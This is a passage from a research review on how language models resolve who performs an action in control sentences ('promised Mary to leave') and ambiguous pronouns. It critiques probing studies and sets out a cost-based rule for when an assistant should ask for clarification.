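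They also explain why a model would have trouble learning the pattern from text. An infinitive like "to leave" has the same form whoever leaves. A reflexive would show who the subject is, but in the more than a billion words of the Corpus of Contemporary American English, they found only one example of a reflexive after "promise" that agrees with the person promising.

Spanish makes a better test, because many adjectives show gender. In "María le prometió a Manuel ser más ordenada" ("María promised Manuel to be tidier"), the feminine ending on "ordenada" means that María will be tidier. In *Dependency resolution at the syntax-semantics interface*, De-Dios-Flores, García-Amboage and Garcia (2023) wrote 96 items of this kind, each in eight versions, for a total of 768 sentences. The versions varied the type of control, whether the adjective agreed in gender with the correct person, and whether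 it agreed with the other person. They chose 24 verbs that Spanish speakers had interpreted consistently in an earlier study.

Forty native speakers rated the sentences from 1 to 7. They rated those with the wrong ending much lower, equally so for subject and object control. When the researchers converted the ratings into right and wrong answers, people were more than 85% accurate in every condition. They were slightly more tolerant of a wrong ending if it matched the other person in the sentence. English speakers disagree about whether "promised Joe to call" is acceptable, but these ratings suggest that the Spanish construction is ordinary.

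The researchers then blanked out the adjective and compared the probabilities that six models gave to its masculine and feminine forms. These were BERT-type models, which fill in missing words and don't hold conversations. Overall accuracy ranged from 61% to 83%, but in half of the sentences both people had the same gender, so a model could choose the wrong person and still get the ending right. In subject-control sentences where the genders differed, as with María and Manuel, accuracy fell far below chance. In object-control sentences, the other person's gender made little or no difference.

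The models mostly made the adjective agree with the nearest noun. De-Dios-Flores and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the names with pronouns and when they tested models trained on Galician. This is the best evidence that some language models follow the nearest-noun rule, because the human ratings show that the sentences were clear.

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds (2022), in *Discontinuous Constituency and BERT*, generated Dutch sentences that put one control verb inside another, such as the Dutch for "the teacher asks the dog to promise the student not to eat the exercises", where the dog must both make the promise and keep it. They trained a small add-on to pair each verb with its subject, using the internal states of two Dutch models. With the two models, it was right for 97.6% and 92.5% of the verbs in ordinary written Dutch, but for only 48% and 40.6% in the generated sentences.

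The nearest-noun rule doesn't explain these failures well. One of the two models was almost equally bad at subject and object control, and both often changed their answers when only the nouns and verbs changed. Further training on one example of each of 307 sentence patterns raised the better model to 92.4%. But Kogkalidis and Wijnholds tested it on the same patterns with different words, so it may have learned where the right noun appears in each pattern without learning how control works.

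Language models therefore don't all use the same shortcut. GPT-2 and the Spanish models tended to choose the nearest noun as the understood subject, while the GPT-Neo models tended to choose the first. The test methods probably explain part of the difference, since a question that lists two names can influence the answer in ways that a blank in a sentence can't.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

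A model that gives a wrong answer may never have worked out who acts, or it may have worked it out but not used it. In a third experiment, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme asked models whether a participant in an event had acted on purpose. GPT-J was right 69% of the time, although its answers to control questions fitted a rule based on word order alone. The researchers then suggested that some models contain information about people's roles but may not use it to answer control questions.

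In September 2026, Lu, Wang and Huang tested this directly in *Encoded but Not Decoded*. They wrote 48 sentences, with eight object-control and eight subject-control sentences each in English, Chinese and German. They measured each model's grasp of each sentence in three ways, all involving a choice between the same two people. In "John promised Mary to leave early", the correct candidate c* is John and the wrong one c̄ is Mary.

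The first measure is the model's answer, which they call behavior. In the question format, the prompt asks who is understood to leave early. In the paraphrase format, the model chooses between "John is understood to leave early" and the same sentence with Mary. For a sentence x in prompt format p, the score of a candidate c is the log-probability that the model gives to it as the continuation:

s_B(c, x) = log P(c | p(x))

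The model is right if c* has the higher score. Accuracy is the share of items for which this happens.

The other two measures use hidden states. A language model passes a text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. Lu and colleagues call this matrix the LM head, and "output map" describes what it does. For their second measure, they apply the output map early, to the hidden state h_l(x) at layer l:

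s_LM(c, x, l) = (W_U h_l(x))_c

The result shows which of the two names the model would favor if it stopped at that layer. The reported accuracy is the best across all layers. But the output map was trained to read the final layer, so low accuracy at an earlier layer may only mean that the numbers there are in a different format.

The third measure is a probe, a small classifier that learns to pick the right person from the hidden states. It computes

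g(h) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability. The input h comes from the positions of the two names and the infinitive, in five different combinations. Lu and colleagues train each probe on 47 items and test it on the remaining one, repeat this for all 48, and report the best accuracy over all layers and combinations.

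In all seven of the study's main models, the output map was at least as accurate as the model's answers, and the probe was at least as accurate as the output map. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, a model with 0.6 billion parameters and extra training to follow instructions, averaged 0.510 on its answers, 0.667 with the output map and 0.833 with the probe. The largest gap in the study was on subject-control questions, where this model's answers scored 0.250 and the probe scored 0.903. The much larger Qwen3-14B Instruct scored 0.583 on subject-control paraphrases, while the probe scored 1.000.

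Lu and colleagues infer that the models represent the right person but default to the nearest noun when they answer. If so, the models are failing to use information they already represent, and a company might fix this without teaching its model more grammar. The numbers support this inference less strongly than they appear to, though for different reasons in the small model and the large one.

### Does the small model have the answer?

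The three measures rank in this order partly because of how Lu and colleagues calculate them. The answer score is an average over two prompt formats, while the other two scores are the best of many attempts. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, each probed with five input combinations, so its reported probe score is the best of about 200. If 200 independent probes guessed at random on 48 items, the best would score about 0.70 on average. The actual effect is smaller because probes at neighboring layers are similar. Choosing the best of many probes could explain Gemma-4 E4B's top probe score of 0.604, but not scores of 0.9 or more.

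A larger problem is that a probe can learn which verbs go with which answer. All eight German subject-control sentences use "versprach" ("promised"), and four of the eight English ones use "promised". A probe trained on several "promised" sentences where the answer is the subject can get the next one right, whether or not the model has worked out who leaves.

Lu and colleagues checked for this in an appendix by training the probe on all the verbs but one and testing it on the one left out. For Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, subject-control accuracy dropped from 0.903 to 0.472, roughly the level of guessing. The version of that model without instruction training dropped from 0.917 to 0.500, and Llama-3.2-1B, also without instruction training, dropped from 0.917 to 0.250. All six of the smaller main models failed this check on subject control.

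The gap between 0.250 and 0.903 is therefore poor evidence that the small model represents the right answer internally, because the probe had mostly learned to identify the verbs. Lu and colleagues say in their discussion that verb identity "diluted" the result for the smaller models, but their abstract presents this gap as the study's largest without mentioning the problem.

Qwen3-14B, the larger model, passed the test with held-out verbs. Its best subject-control probe that reads the second name and the infinitive scored 0.972 on verbs held out of training, down only slightly from 0.986. German had only one subject-control verb, so the probe had to classify all eight German subject-control sentences after seeing subject control only in English and Chinese. The model must therefore represent something that "promise" verbs share across the three languages.

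It is less clear that the probe is detecting who leaves. In every subject-control item the right answer is the subject, and in every object-control item it is the object. A probe that can distinguish verbs like "promise" from verbs like "tell" will therefore score 1.000 without any information about who leaves. Lu and colleagues recognize this overlap. They explain that they trained on both types together because, with only one type, all the labels would be the same and any probe would succeed. Holding out verbs stops the probe from memorizing individual words, but not from identifying a class of verbs by their meaning.

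Knowing the class of the verb is still useful, and Sag and Pollard's theory relies on it. But a model could represent "promised" as a verb of commitment without inferring that John is the one leaving. To tell whether a model finds the understood subject or only knows the verb's class, the researchers would need sentences where the class doesn't settle the answer, such as "John promised Mary to be allowed to leave", where Mary is the one who gets to leave.

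### Does the large model fail to use it?

Qwen3-14B may appear to follow the nearest noun only because it tends to choose option B. In the paraphrase format, the model chooses between options A and B, and in the published example A names the subject of the sentence and B the object. If all the items follow that order, a model that tends to choose B will do well on object control and badly on subject control, just as it would if it followed the nearest noun.

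Lu and colleagues ran two versions of the choice, averaging over both orders in each. The table compares the results with their original ones for two of the Qwen models.

| Measure | 0.6B Instruct, object control | 0.6B Instruct, subject control | 14B Instruct, object control | 14B Instruct, subject control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.583 | 0.250 | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| Paraphrase | 0.708 | 0.500 | 0.958 | 0.583 |
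| Forced choice, both orders | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.938 |
| Label choice, both orders | 0.479 | 0.646 | 0.917 | 0.958 |
| Best probe | 0.847 | 0.903 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With both orders, Qwen3-14B scored 0.938 and 0.958 on subject control, slightly better than on object control. Its gap to the probe, which had been 0.417 in the paraphrase format, almost disappeared. In the question format, it already had hardly any special trouble with subject control, since its scores of 0.833 and 0.792 differ by only one correct answer (20 and 19 out of 24).

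Lu and colleagues treat the order of the options as ruled out as an explanation. But in the main text they argue this only from the 0.6B model, which scored 0.500 and 0.562 overall with both orders and so stayed below its probe. That model was guessing, and it no longer did worse on subject control than on object control. The main text also compares the balanced scores with those from the output map, which an appendix warns against.

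One result does support the original claim. With another method, contrastive scoring, which the paper reports without averaging over orders, Qwen3-14B scored 0.917 on object control and 0.500 on subject control. The model can evidently do badly on "promised" in some forms of the test. This seems more like sensitivity to the form of the question than a general failure to use what it knows.

The nearest-noun rule also fits the small models less well than the paper suggests. Before instruction training, Qwen3-0.6B did better on subject-control questions (0.708) than on object-control ones (0.375), the same pattern Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found in the GPT-Neo family.

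All of these scores are based on few sentences. There are eight items for each type of control in each language, so a single item moves the score by 12.5 percentage points. The score of 0.250 is 6 correct answers out of 24, and the larger model's 0.583 is 14 out of 24, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Lu and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals that are 0.23 to 0.42 wide. In English, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct had an average answer score of 0.688 and a best probe score of 0.812, a difference of about two sentences. Most of that model's gap between answer and probe scores came from Chinese and German.

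Some of the Chinese items may have more than one correct answer. The Chinese subject-control example uses "dāying", which can mean "agree to" as well as "promise", so the sentence can probably also mean that the first man agreed to let the second one leave. Linguists have reasons for the usual subject-control label. *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?* (2026), for example, analyzes the Cantonese verb for "promise" as a subject-control verb. But if a sentence allows both readings, a model that picks the second man as the one leaving hasn't made an error.

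### What instruction training changes

Instruction training, which assistants go through, may make models worse at control. Lu and colleagues compared models before and after this training. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average answer score fell from 0.594 to 0.510, and the best probe score fell from 0.938 to 0.833. They emphasize that the answer score fell more in relative terms (14.1% against 11.2%), but the probe score fell more in absolute terms (0.105 against 0.084).

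The other pairs of models don't follow one pattern. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe score fell more than the answer score by either calculation. In Llama-3.2-3B, the answer score stayed at 0.708 while the probe score fell from 0.958 to 0.750. In Qwen3-1.7B, the answer score rose from 0.708 to 0.771. The two Llama pairs are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that instruction training can change how a model uses information without changing the information itself. With 48 items, the safest reading is that the training affects scores differently in different models.

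Probes only show that information is present. Finding out what affects the answer requires changing something inside the model. Lu and colleagues first tried steering, adding the direction that the probe had found to the model's hidden states at strengths from −5 to +5. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, this changed none of the answers to 18 subject-control questions that the model had got wrong and 14 object-control questions that it had got right. The model apparently doesn't base its answers on the direction that the probe reads, as one would expect if the probe had mainly learned to recognize verbs.

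They then tried activation patching, in which they copied the model's hidden states at a single layer from its run on one sentence, the donor, into its run on another sentence of the same language and control type. A patch counted as a rescue if it changed a wrong answer to the right one. To control for the effect of disturbing the hidden states, they subtracted the rescue rate for incorrect donors from the rate for correct ones.

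In two models without instruction training, patching worked best close to the layer where the probe had done best, with net rescue rates of 0.21 and 0.24. In two instruction-trained models, patching worked best at a later layer than the probe. For Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the best layer was 26 for patching and 16 for the probe, with a net rescue rate of 0.37. For Qwen3-14B Instruct, the best layers were 27 and 17, with a rate of 0.19. Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction training moves the usable form of the information about ten layers later.

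Patching is better evidence than probing because it changes the model's answers. But the figure of ten layers depends on which probe is used. The rescue rates are for subject control, and the small model's best subject-control probe was at layer 19, not 16. For the 14B model, the probe that held up best in the held-out-verb check was at layer 22. With those probes, the shift is seven layers for the small model and five for the 14B model. Only Qwen3-0.6B was tested both with and without instruction training, so the comparison between the two groups depends largely on one pair of models.

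For object control, some patches from correct donors did worse than patches from incorrect ones, by as much as 0.42. Lu and colleagues suggest that the instruction-trained models have not yet determined which person is meant at that point. That may be right, but they didn't predict the result, and the result makes the successes on subject control harder to interpret.

### Other evidence that probes and answers differ

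Studies of other kinds of grammar also find that probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a model does. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical links between words in 32 models, then tested the same models on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature under study. Across the whole test, probe accuracy didn't predict which models would do well. The test covered many types of sentence, not control in particular, but the result is a good reason not to treat a high probe score as a sign that an assistant will read instructions correctly.

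Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, compared control with raising, using more than 33,000 sentences such as "They wanted to annoy him" (control) and "They seemed to annoy him" (raising). Linguists think that "wanted" takes a larger clause than "seemed", and a probe estimated longer distances between content words after control verbs, as that theory predicts. The models tested included GPT-2, which failed Lee and Schuster's test, so a model can apparently represent part of the structure of a control sentence and still link a later word to the wrong noun. Kennedy didn't test whether the models identify who acts, and "they" do the annoying in both sentences.

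A probe can also miss information because it is applied to the wrong part of the model. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied simpler sentences, in which one person acts on another. It found little information about who did what in the hidden states of four models, but some attention heads, the components that move information between words, tracked it reliably whatever the sentence structure. Lu and colleagues probed and patched only hidden states, and they suggest examining attention heads next.

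### Newer and larger models

Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of control sentences on a frontier model or on a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, though one may exist. Until one is found, the failures of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and the Spanish BERT models can't be assumed to apply to current assistants, which are far larger and were trained very differently.

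Lu and colleagues compared the probabilities of ready-made answers, so their models could not write anything first. This matters in particular because a reasoning model could apply Postal's test before answering and turn "Avery promised Casey to come" into "I will come".

The closest results for stronger models come from other difficult constructions. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) includes garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. In "While the cowboy rode the horse sweated profusely", most people at first think the cowboy rode the horse. GPT-5 correctly answered 46.8% of the questions about such sentences and 93.7% of those about the other structures. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and a control sentence like "Avery promised Casey to come" doesn't require readers to regroup the words,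 but the result shows that a capable model can have trouble with one construction while handling others well.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 9,720 questions about who did what in 360 sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog that the mouse feared chased meowed". Reasoning models were more accurate than others, but their written steps sometimes relied on plausibility rather than sentence structure. That shortcut could lead a model to misread who is bound by a promise. In "The client promised the accountant to file the tax return", the client is the one who will file it, although filing tax returns is normally the accountant's job.

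Two other studies looked at whether newer models favor the nearest noun. *Clause-Internal or Clause-External?* (Karakaş, 2026) tested Turkish reflexives that could refer to a nearer or a more distant noun. One model adapted to Turkish chose the nearer noun about 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, divided its answers almost evenly. *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues) tested phrases like "the assistant of the manager who called", where either person may have called. Three models consistently preferred the nearer noun in six languages, and people didn't. If nothing in the context settles who called, this preference is a way of guessing rather than a misreading. An AI assistant with the same preference, asked to contact the person who called, would often contact the manager without noticing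 the ambiguity.

The best available hint of how frontier models handle short sentences with "promised" comes from Qwen3-14B, a small model by current standards. It chose the right person about 95% of the time without writing out any steps, once the order of the options was balanced, and frontier models probably do at least as well. Harder cases remain untested even in the older models, since none of the experiments on control included sentences in which the controller shifts, such as "Cole asked Joe to be allowed to call".

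## Ambiguous pronouns and when to ask who is meant

In "Anna told Maria to file the form," Maria is the one who is supposed to file it. In "Anna told Maria she had to file the form," "she" could mean Maria, if Anna is giving her an instruction or passing one on, or Anna, if Anna is explaining why she can't come to lunch.

Coreference resolution means working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Here the pronoun refers to the bound party. If "she" is Maria, an assistant managing Maria's tasks should add the form to her list. If "she" is Anna, Maria owes nothing. Neither reading identifies the party owed, which might be an employer or a tax office.

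The verb after the pronoun affects how ambiguous the sentence is. Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar (2023), in *AmbiCoref*, contrast "Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian", which most people take to be about Emily, with "Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian", which could be about either woman. This is probably because Jessica already knows whom she saw but may not know that she bored someone. Sentences about duties are probably ambiguous for the same reason. In "Anna told Maria that she has to file the form", Maria may not know that the duty is hers, so Anna has a reason to tell her. But Yuan and colleagues didn't design their sentences to test duties.

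### Who "we" includes

In "We'll send the report by Friday", "we" normally includes the speaker but doesn't specify who else. Inclusive "we" includes the person spoken to (the addressee), and exclusive "we" doesn't. Quechua and many other languages have separate words for the two, but English doesn't. In *Who is we?*, Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Bernauer (2022) follow the linguist Michael Cysouw in also dividing inclusive "we" by whether it includes anyone besides the speaker and addressee. The table applies these senses to Alice saying the sentence to Bob.

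| Sense of "we" | Who will send the report | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive, two people | Alice and Bob | Alice, and Bob if he agrees |
| Inclusive, with others | Alice, Bob and, say, Carol | Alice, and Bob and Carol if they agree |
| Exclusive | Alice and others, or some of them, but not Bob | Alice or her team, who may owe Bob the report |

Alice can't commit Bob just by including him in "we", so she is only proposing an obligation for him until he agrees. Her sentence is partly a promise and partly a request. An assistant in Bob's position should accept or decline so that Alice knows whether she has help.

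Some uses of "we" fit neither sense. A doctor who asks "How are we feeling today?" means the patient, and a manager who tells an assistant "We need to send the report by Friday" may mean that the assistant should send it. Other words in the sentence often help identify who is meant. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) gives "We didn't ask you to do that" as an example of exclusive "we". Here "you" is clearly outside the group, although in a group chat it may be uncertain who "you" refers to.

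The distinction doesn't settle the case of the quarterly report. Alice was speaking to Dana, so her "we" was almost certainly exclusive, but that only rules out Dana. The assistant was a bystander, so even if Alice had been speaking Quechua, it wouldn't have known whether she meant to include it among the people sending the report.

People can disagree about who "we" refers to even when they have the whole text. In *Who is we?*, two of the researchers labeled 1,163 first-person plural pronouns in 36 speeches from the German parliament. They used nine categories: the country, the government, the parliament, a party, a supranational body such as the EU, a committee, a social group such as pensioners, specific individuals, and people in general. The choice of category can change who is bound. "We will invest in social housing" commits the government if a minister says it on the government's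 behalf, but only a party if it appears in that party's election platform.

The two annotators agreed well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much less about specific individuals, a category with only 20 examples. This is unfortunate because "we" in an office often means a few particular colleagues. Their rules also required exactly one label for each pronoun, although politicians sometimes leave "we" vague on purpose.

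Rehbein and colleagues then tested whether a program could predict the labels. Always choosing the most common label for each form of the pronoun was right 36.6% of the time, and their best model, based on a German version of BERT, reached 51.8%. These results are mainly of historical interest now, but they show that it helps to know who is speaking. Members of the governing parties produced 166 of the 167 uses that meant the government, but the model was given only the paragraph around each pronoun, not the speaker's party. An assistant that is given the sender's identity and job has a considerable advantage over that model.

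### Choosing a referent and noticing an ambiguity

A good reader notices when the context doesn't settle who a pronoun refers to. In *CORRECT-DETECT*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could do this and still say who the pronoun refers to in clear sentences. They used 1,930 sentences from *AmbiCoref*, about half of them clear and half ambiguous. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" is Matthew. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", "she" could be either woman. The clear sentences strongly favor one reading, though an unusual context could reverse it.

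For comparison, Shore and colleagues used human judgments that Yuan and colleagues had collected. Respondents could say that the pronoun definitely or probably meant the first person in the sentence, that it definitely or probably meant the second, or that it was mostly ambiguous. On clear sentences, a "definitely" or "probably" answer counted as correct if it picked the right person. On ambiguous sentences, every answer except "definitely" counted as noticing the ambiguity. People scored 76.8% on the clear sentences and 78.5% on the ambiguous ones.

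The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and, for two prompts, OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The basic prompt contained only the sentence and a question such as "Who wanted to ask a question?" The other prompts let the model answer "ambiguous" when appropriate. The table omits one of these, which asked about doubt.

| Reader and prompt | Clear sentences answered correctly | Ambiguous sentences noticed |
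|---|---|---|
| People, five possible answers | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1, basic | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1, answer "ambiguous" if it is | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1, stop and consider the context | 61.5% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1, wait | 63.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1, think step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, answer "ambiguous" if it is | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, stop and consider the context | 37.3% | 89.7% |
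| GPT-4o, wait | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, think step by step | 17.1% | 93.3% |
| o3, answer "ambiguous" if it is | 41.6% | 73.2% |
| o3, stop and consider the context | 36.0% | 84.5% |

No prompt produced high scores on both measures, a pattern Shore and colleagues call the correct-detect trade-off. With the basic prompt, Llama chose the right person more often than people did but almost never detected an ambiguity. With the "wait" prompt, GPT-4o detected nearly every ambiguity but got only 5.2% of the clear sentences right, presumably because it called most of those ambiguous too. An assistant like that would ask about almost every pronoun. The prompt's wording probably contributed, since the question of whether "the ambiguity here" can be resolved implies that there is one.

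Much of the prompts' effect was to change how readily the models said "ambiguous". If a model always knew the right person in a clear sentence but said "ambiguous" at random, its scores on clear and ambiguous sentences would add up to about 100. GPT-4o's scores add up to 127 at best and Llama's to 118, so the models could tell the two kinds of sentence apart, but not very well.

The table probably exaggerates the gap between people and models, because the scoring favored people. Their scores add up to 155, but someone who answered "probably the first person" every time would score about 175. They would notice 100% of the ambiguities and get about 75% of the clear sentences right, because *AmbiCoref* makes the first person the right answer in three of its four types of sentence. The prompts that mentioned ambiguity gave the models no such middle option. But the gap is real. When Shore and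 colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Llama the five options, people changed their answers between clear and ambiguous sentences far more than the models did.

Given the five options, GPT-4o picked the right person and said "definitely" in 52.3% of clear sentences about men and 34.9% of those about women. Llama had a similar gap, while the gap for human participants was less than four points. If this carries over to the workplace, an assistant would more often misjudge or be unsure who is bound when the people involved are women.

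Shore and colleagues suspect that training rewards confident guesses over admitting uncertainty. It is unknown whether the trade-off extends to other kinds of ambiguity. On a different task with 62 pairs of examples, GPT-4o and Llama detected between 0% and 21% of the ambiguities, too few to show a trade-off.

### What newer models do with "they"

Newer models are better at working out who a pronoun refers to. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 model set-ups whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one specific person. Kimi K3 was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the annotators with a background in English or linguistics. Only one person scored higher, at 95.7%. Whether "they" means one person or several matters for commitments, because "They'll send the file"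 can mean that one colleague will do it or that a team will.

Hartmann left out completely ambiguous comments, so Kimi K3's score doesn't show whether the model would notice one. The closest evidence comes from GPT-5, which could look up the discussion around a comment. It did this for 28 of the 34 comments that Hartmann judged to need it, and for 78 that didn't. When prompted to be cautious about lookups, it checked the discussion for only 25 comments, 14 of which needed it. As with GPT-4o, changing the prompt mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another.

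"They" can also leave it unclear who is in a group. Suppose a note reads, "Alice and Bob had lunch with Dana. They'll send the figures on Monday." "They" probably means only Alice and Bob, but it could include Dana. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) found that three small open models, like people, were more likely to continue with "they" after "the waiter and the waitress" than after "the waiter and the customer". The models could sometimes identify the possible referents of an ambiguous pronoun, but they had trouble recognizing the ambiguity unless a prompt asked about it. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) traced how models link such pronouns to people and things, and found attention heads that identify which ones form a group.

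### How rarely people ask

People often notice an ambiguity and carry on without asking. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from a building task in the video game Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see the target structure but can't build, and tells the other player, the builder, how to place colored blocks. Experts had marked phrases with more than one possible referent, such as "the red end" when either end might be meant.

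The conversations contained 16 ambiguous references to objects in the game, and the builders asked about none of them. They did ask other questions, such as "what color blocks?" when the architect had not given a color. They also tended to build something first and then ask "like that?" In one conversation, the architect told the builder to put blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work.

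Madge and colleagues gave several models the same conversations up to the ambiguous phrase. Llama 3.3 70B asked relevant questions about five of the references, the most of any model, while the lowest count was zero. For "the red end", Llama asked which end was meant and gave the coordinates of both. Madge and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more likely to ask. But the builder's prompt said that the model "MUST include a question" if an instruction was potentially unclear, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would ask without being told to.

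The players' guesses made sense in this game, where a misplaced block is easy to remove. Guessing would make less sense if the ambiguous word determined who should email a client.

### A rule for when to ask

An assistant can compare the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of a question. Let p be the probability of the likelier reading, L the loss from acting on the wrong one and c the cost of asking. If the assistant acts now, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. It should ask when

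(1 − p)L > c

Suppose a mistake about who should send the report would take 20 minutes to fix and a question would take one minute of Alice's time, so L = 20 and c = 1. If the assistant is 90% sure of its reading, its expected loss from acting is 0.10 × 20 = 2 minutes, so it should ask. If it is 97% sure, the expected loss is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 minutes, so it should act. The break-even point is p = 1 − c/L, or 95%.

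This is a simple case of the method in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which subtracts the expected value of acting now from the expected value of acting after an answer. The agent asks a question when the difference exceeds the burden of asking it. With two readings, a loss of L for choosing the wrong one, and an answer that settles which is meant, the difference is (1 − p)L.

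The formula also shows why a fixed confidence threshold is a poor way to decide when to ask. If a mistake would waste 200 minutes, the break-even point rises to 99.5%. If it would waste only two, the break-even point falls to 50%, and an assistant choosing between two readings should never ask. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease 10. Across all their tasks and costs, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

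People seem to loosely follow something like this rule. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), participants imagined hearing instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to ask a question. On average, ratings rose by about 20 points when an instruction became ambiguous, but adding a third option made no clear difference. Making the consequences of a mistake worse added only about 4 points.

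Participants also said they were less likely to ask "which" than "how" or "when". "Who do you mean?" is closer to a "which" question, so people may be especially reluctant to ask it, and an assistant trained to imitate them might also be less likely to ask it.

### What the rule assumes

The main assumption is that p is well calibrated, meaning that readings the assistant gives a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. Suppose it reports 97% but is right in only 85% of such cases. Its true expected loss is then 0.15 × 20 = 3 minutes, so it should ask, but under the rule it acts. Dong and colleagues take p from the model's own stated probabilities. The *CORRECT-DETECT* results are a reason to be careful with such probabilities, because a model that hardly changes its answers when a sentence becomes ambiguous is probably overconfident about ambiguous sentences.

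The rule also assumes that the answer will settle who is meant. If it has only a 50% chance of doing so, perhaps because Alice may reply "whoever is free", the benefit of asking is halved. At p = 0.90, that benefit then exactly equals the burden of asking.

Choosing the more likely reading is a reliable rule only if both mistakes are equally bad, which is often untrue. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that Alice wants it to send the report. Sending it wrongly would waste 20 minutes, while wrongly holding it back would waste only two. The expected loss is 0.10 × 20 = 2 minutes for sending and 0.90 × 2 = 1.8 minutes for holding back. If the assistant can't ask, it should hold the report back, although Alice probably wants the assistant to send it. If it can ask, it should, because asking takes one minute of her time, less than either expected loss.

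Finally, L and c need a common unit, which is easy for minutes but harder for a client's trust. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that wasting someone's time differs in kind from damage that may be irreversible. The burden of a question also varies with the situation. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), several tasks share one person's attention, so a question about one task leaves less of it for the others. But the agent can keep working while it waits, so the delay matters less. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that theories of this kind all predict that a question's value depends on when the agent asks it.

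### When to act first

If Alice can easily correct a mistake, the assistant can often save her time by acting first. Suppose it adds "send report" to the wrong person's task list and she needs two minutes to move it. Then L = 2, and at p = 0.90 the expected loss is 0.2 minutes, well below the minute a question would take. The builders in Minecraft did much the same when they placed the blocks and then asked "like that?"

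Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a method that takes such corrections into account. It estimates how useful the user's answer to a question would be and how useful a correction would be if the assistant acted first, subtracts a penalty for each, and picks the better option. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user. When the user could correct wrong answers, the method asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. Both numbers rose with every other method in this test.

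Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off well. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not improve consistently. It seemed to use the extra effort trying to write a better answer rather than considering whether it needed more information. This appears to conflict with Madge and colleagues' Minecraft findings, but they had told their models to ask about anything unclear.

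Acting first works only if someone notices the mistake. The simulated users normally corrected answers that missed what they wanted, but real users do so less reliably. Mistakes are harder to notice when the assistant does nothing. If it wrongly decides that Alice's "we" doesn't include it, it sends no message for her to correct, and she may not find out until Dana complains.

The assistant can also start with the part that is easy to undo. It could draft the email to Dana and ask Alice, "Shall I send this, or will you?" If she wants to send it herself, she can use the draft or delete it.

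## Requests that do not say who should act

Alice, Bob and Carol share a channel with their firm's AI assistant. A support ticket is still open although the customer's problem went away yesterday. Alice writes, "Close the ticket." The message doesn't mention anyone, so the assistant has no ambiguous "she" or "we" to resolve. Bob, Carol and the assistant could each close the ticket, and each could assume that Alice meant one of the others.

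### How an imperative finds its performer

The unspoken subject of "Close the ticket" is the addressee. According to the linguist Paul Portner, each person in a conversation has a "to-do list" of the actions that the participants take for granted that person will perform. An imperative adds an action to the addressee's list.

In direct speech, Korean verb endings like the ones that show whether Inho, Hwun or both will swim also determine whose list an action goes on. Pak, Portner and Zanuttini (2008) describe three of them in *Agreement in Promissive, Imperative, and Exhortative Clauses*, using three sentences about buying lunch. The command ending -la puts the action on the addressee's list, the promise ending -ma puts it on the speaker's, and the "let's" ending -ca puts it on both. None of the three sentences needs a spoken subject.

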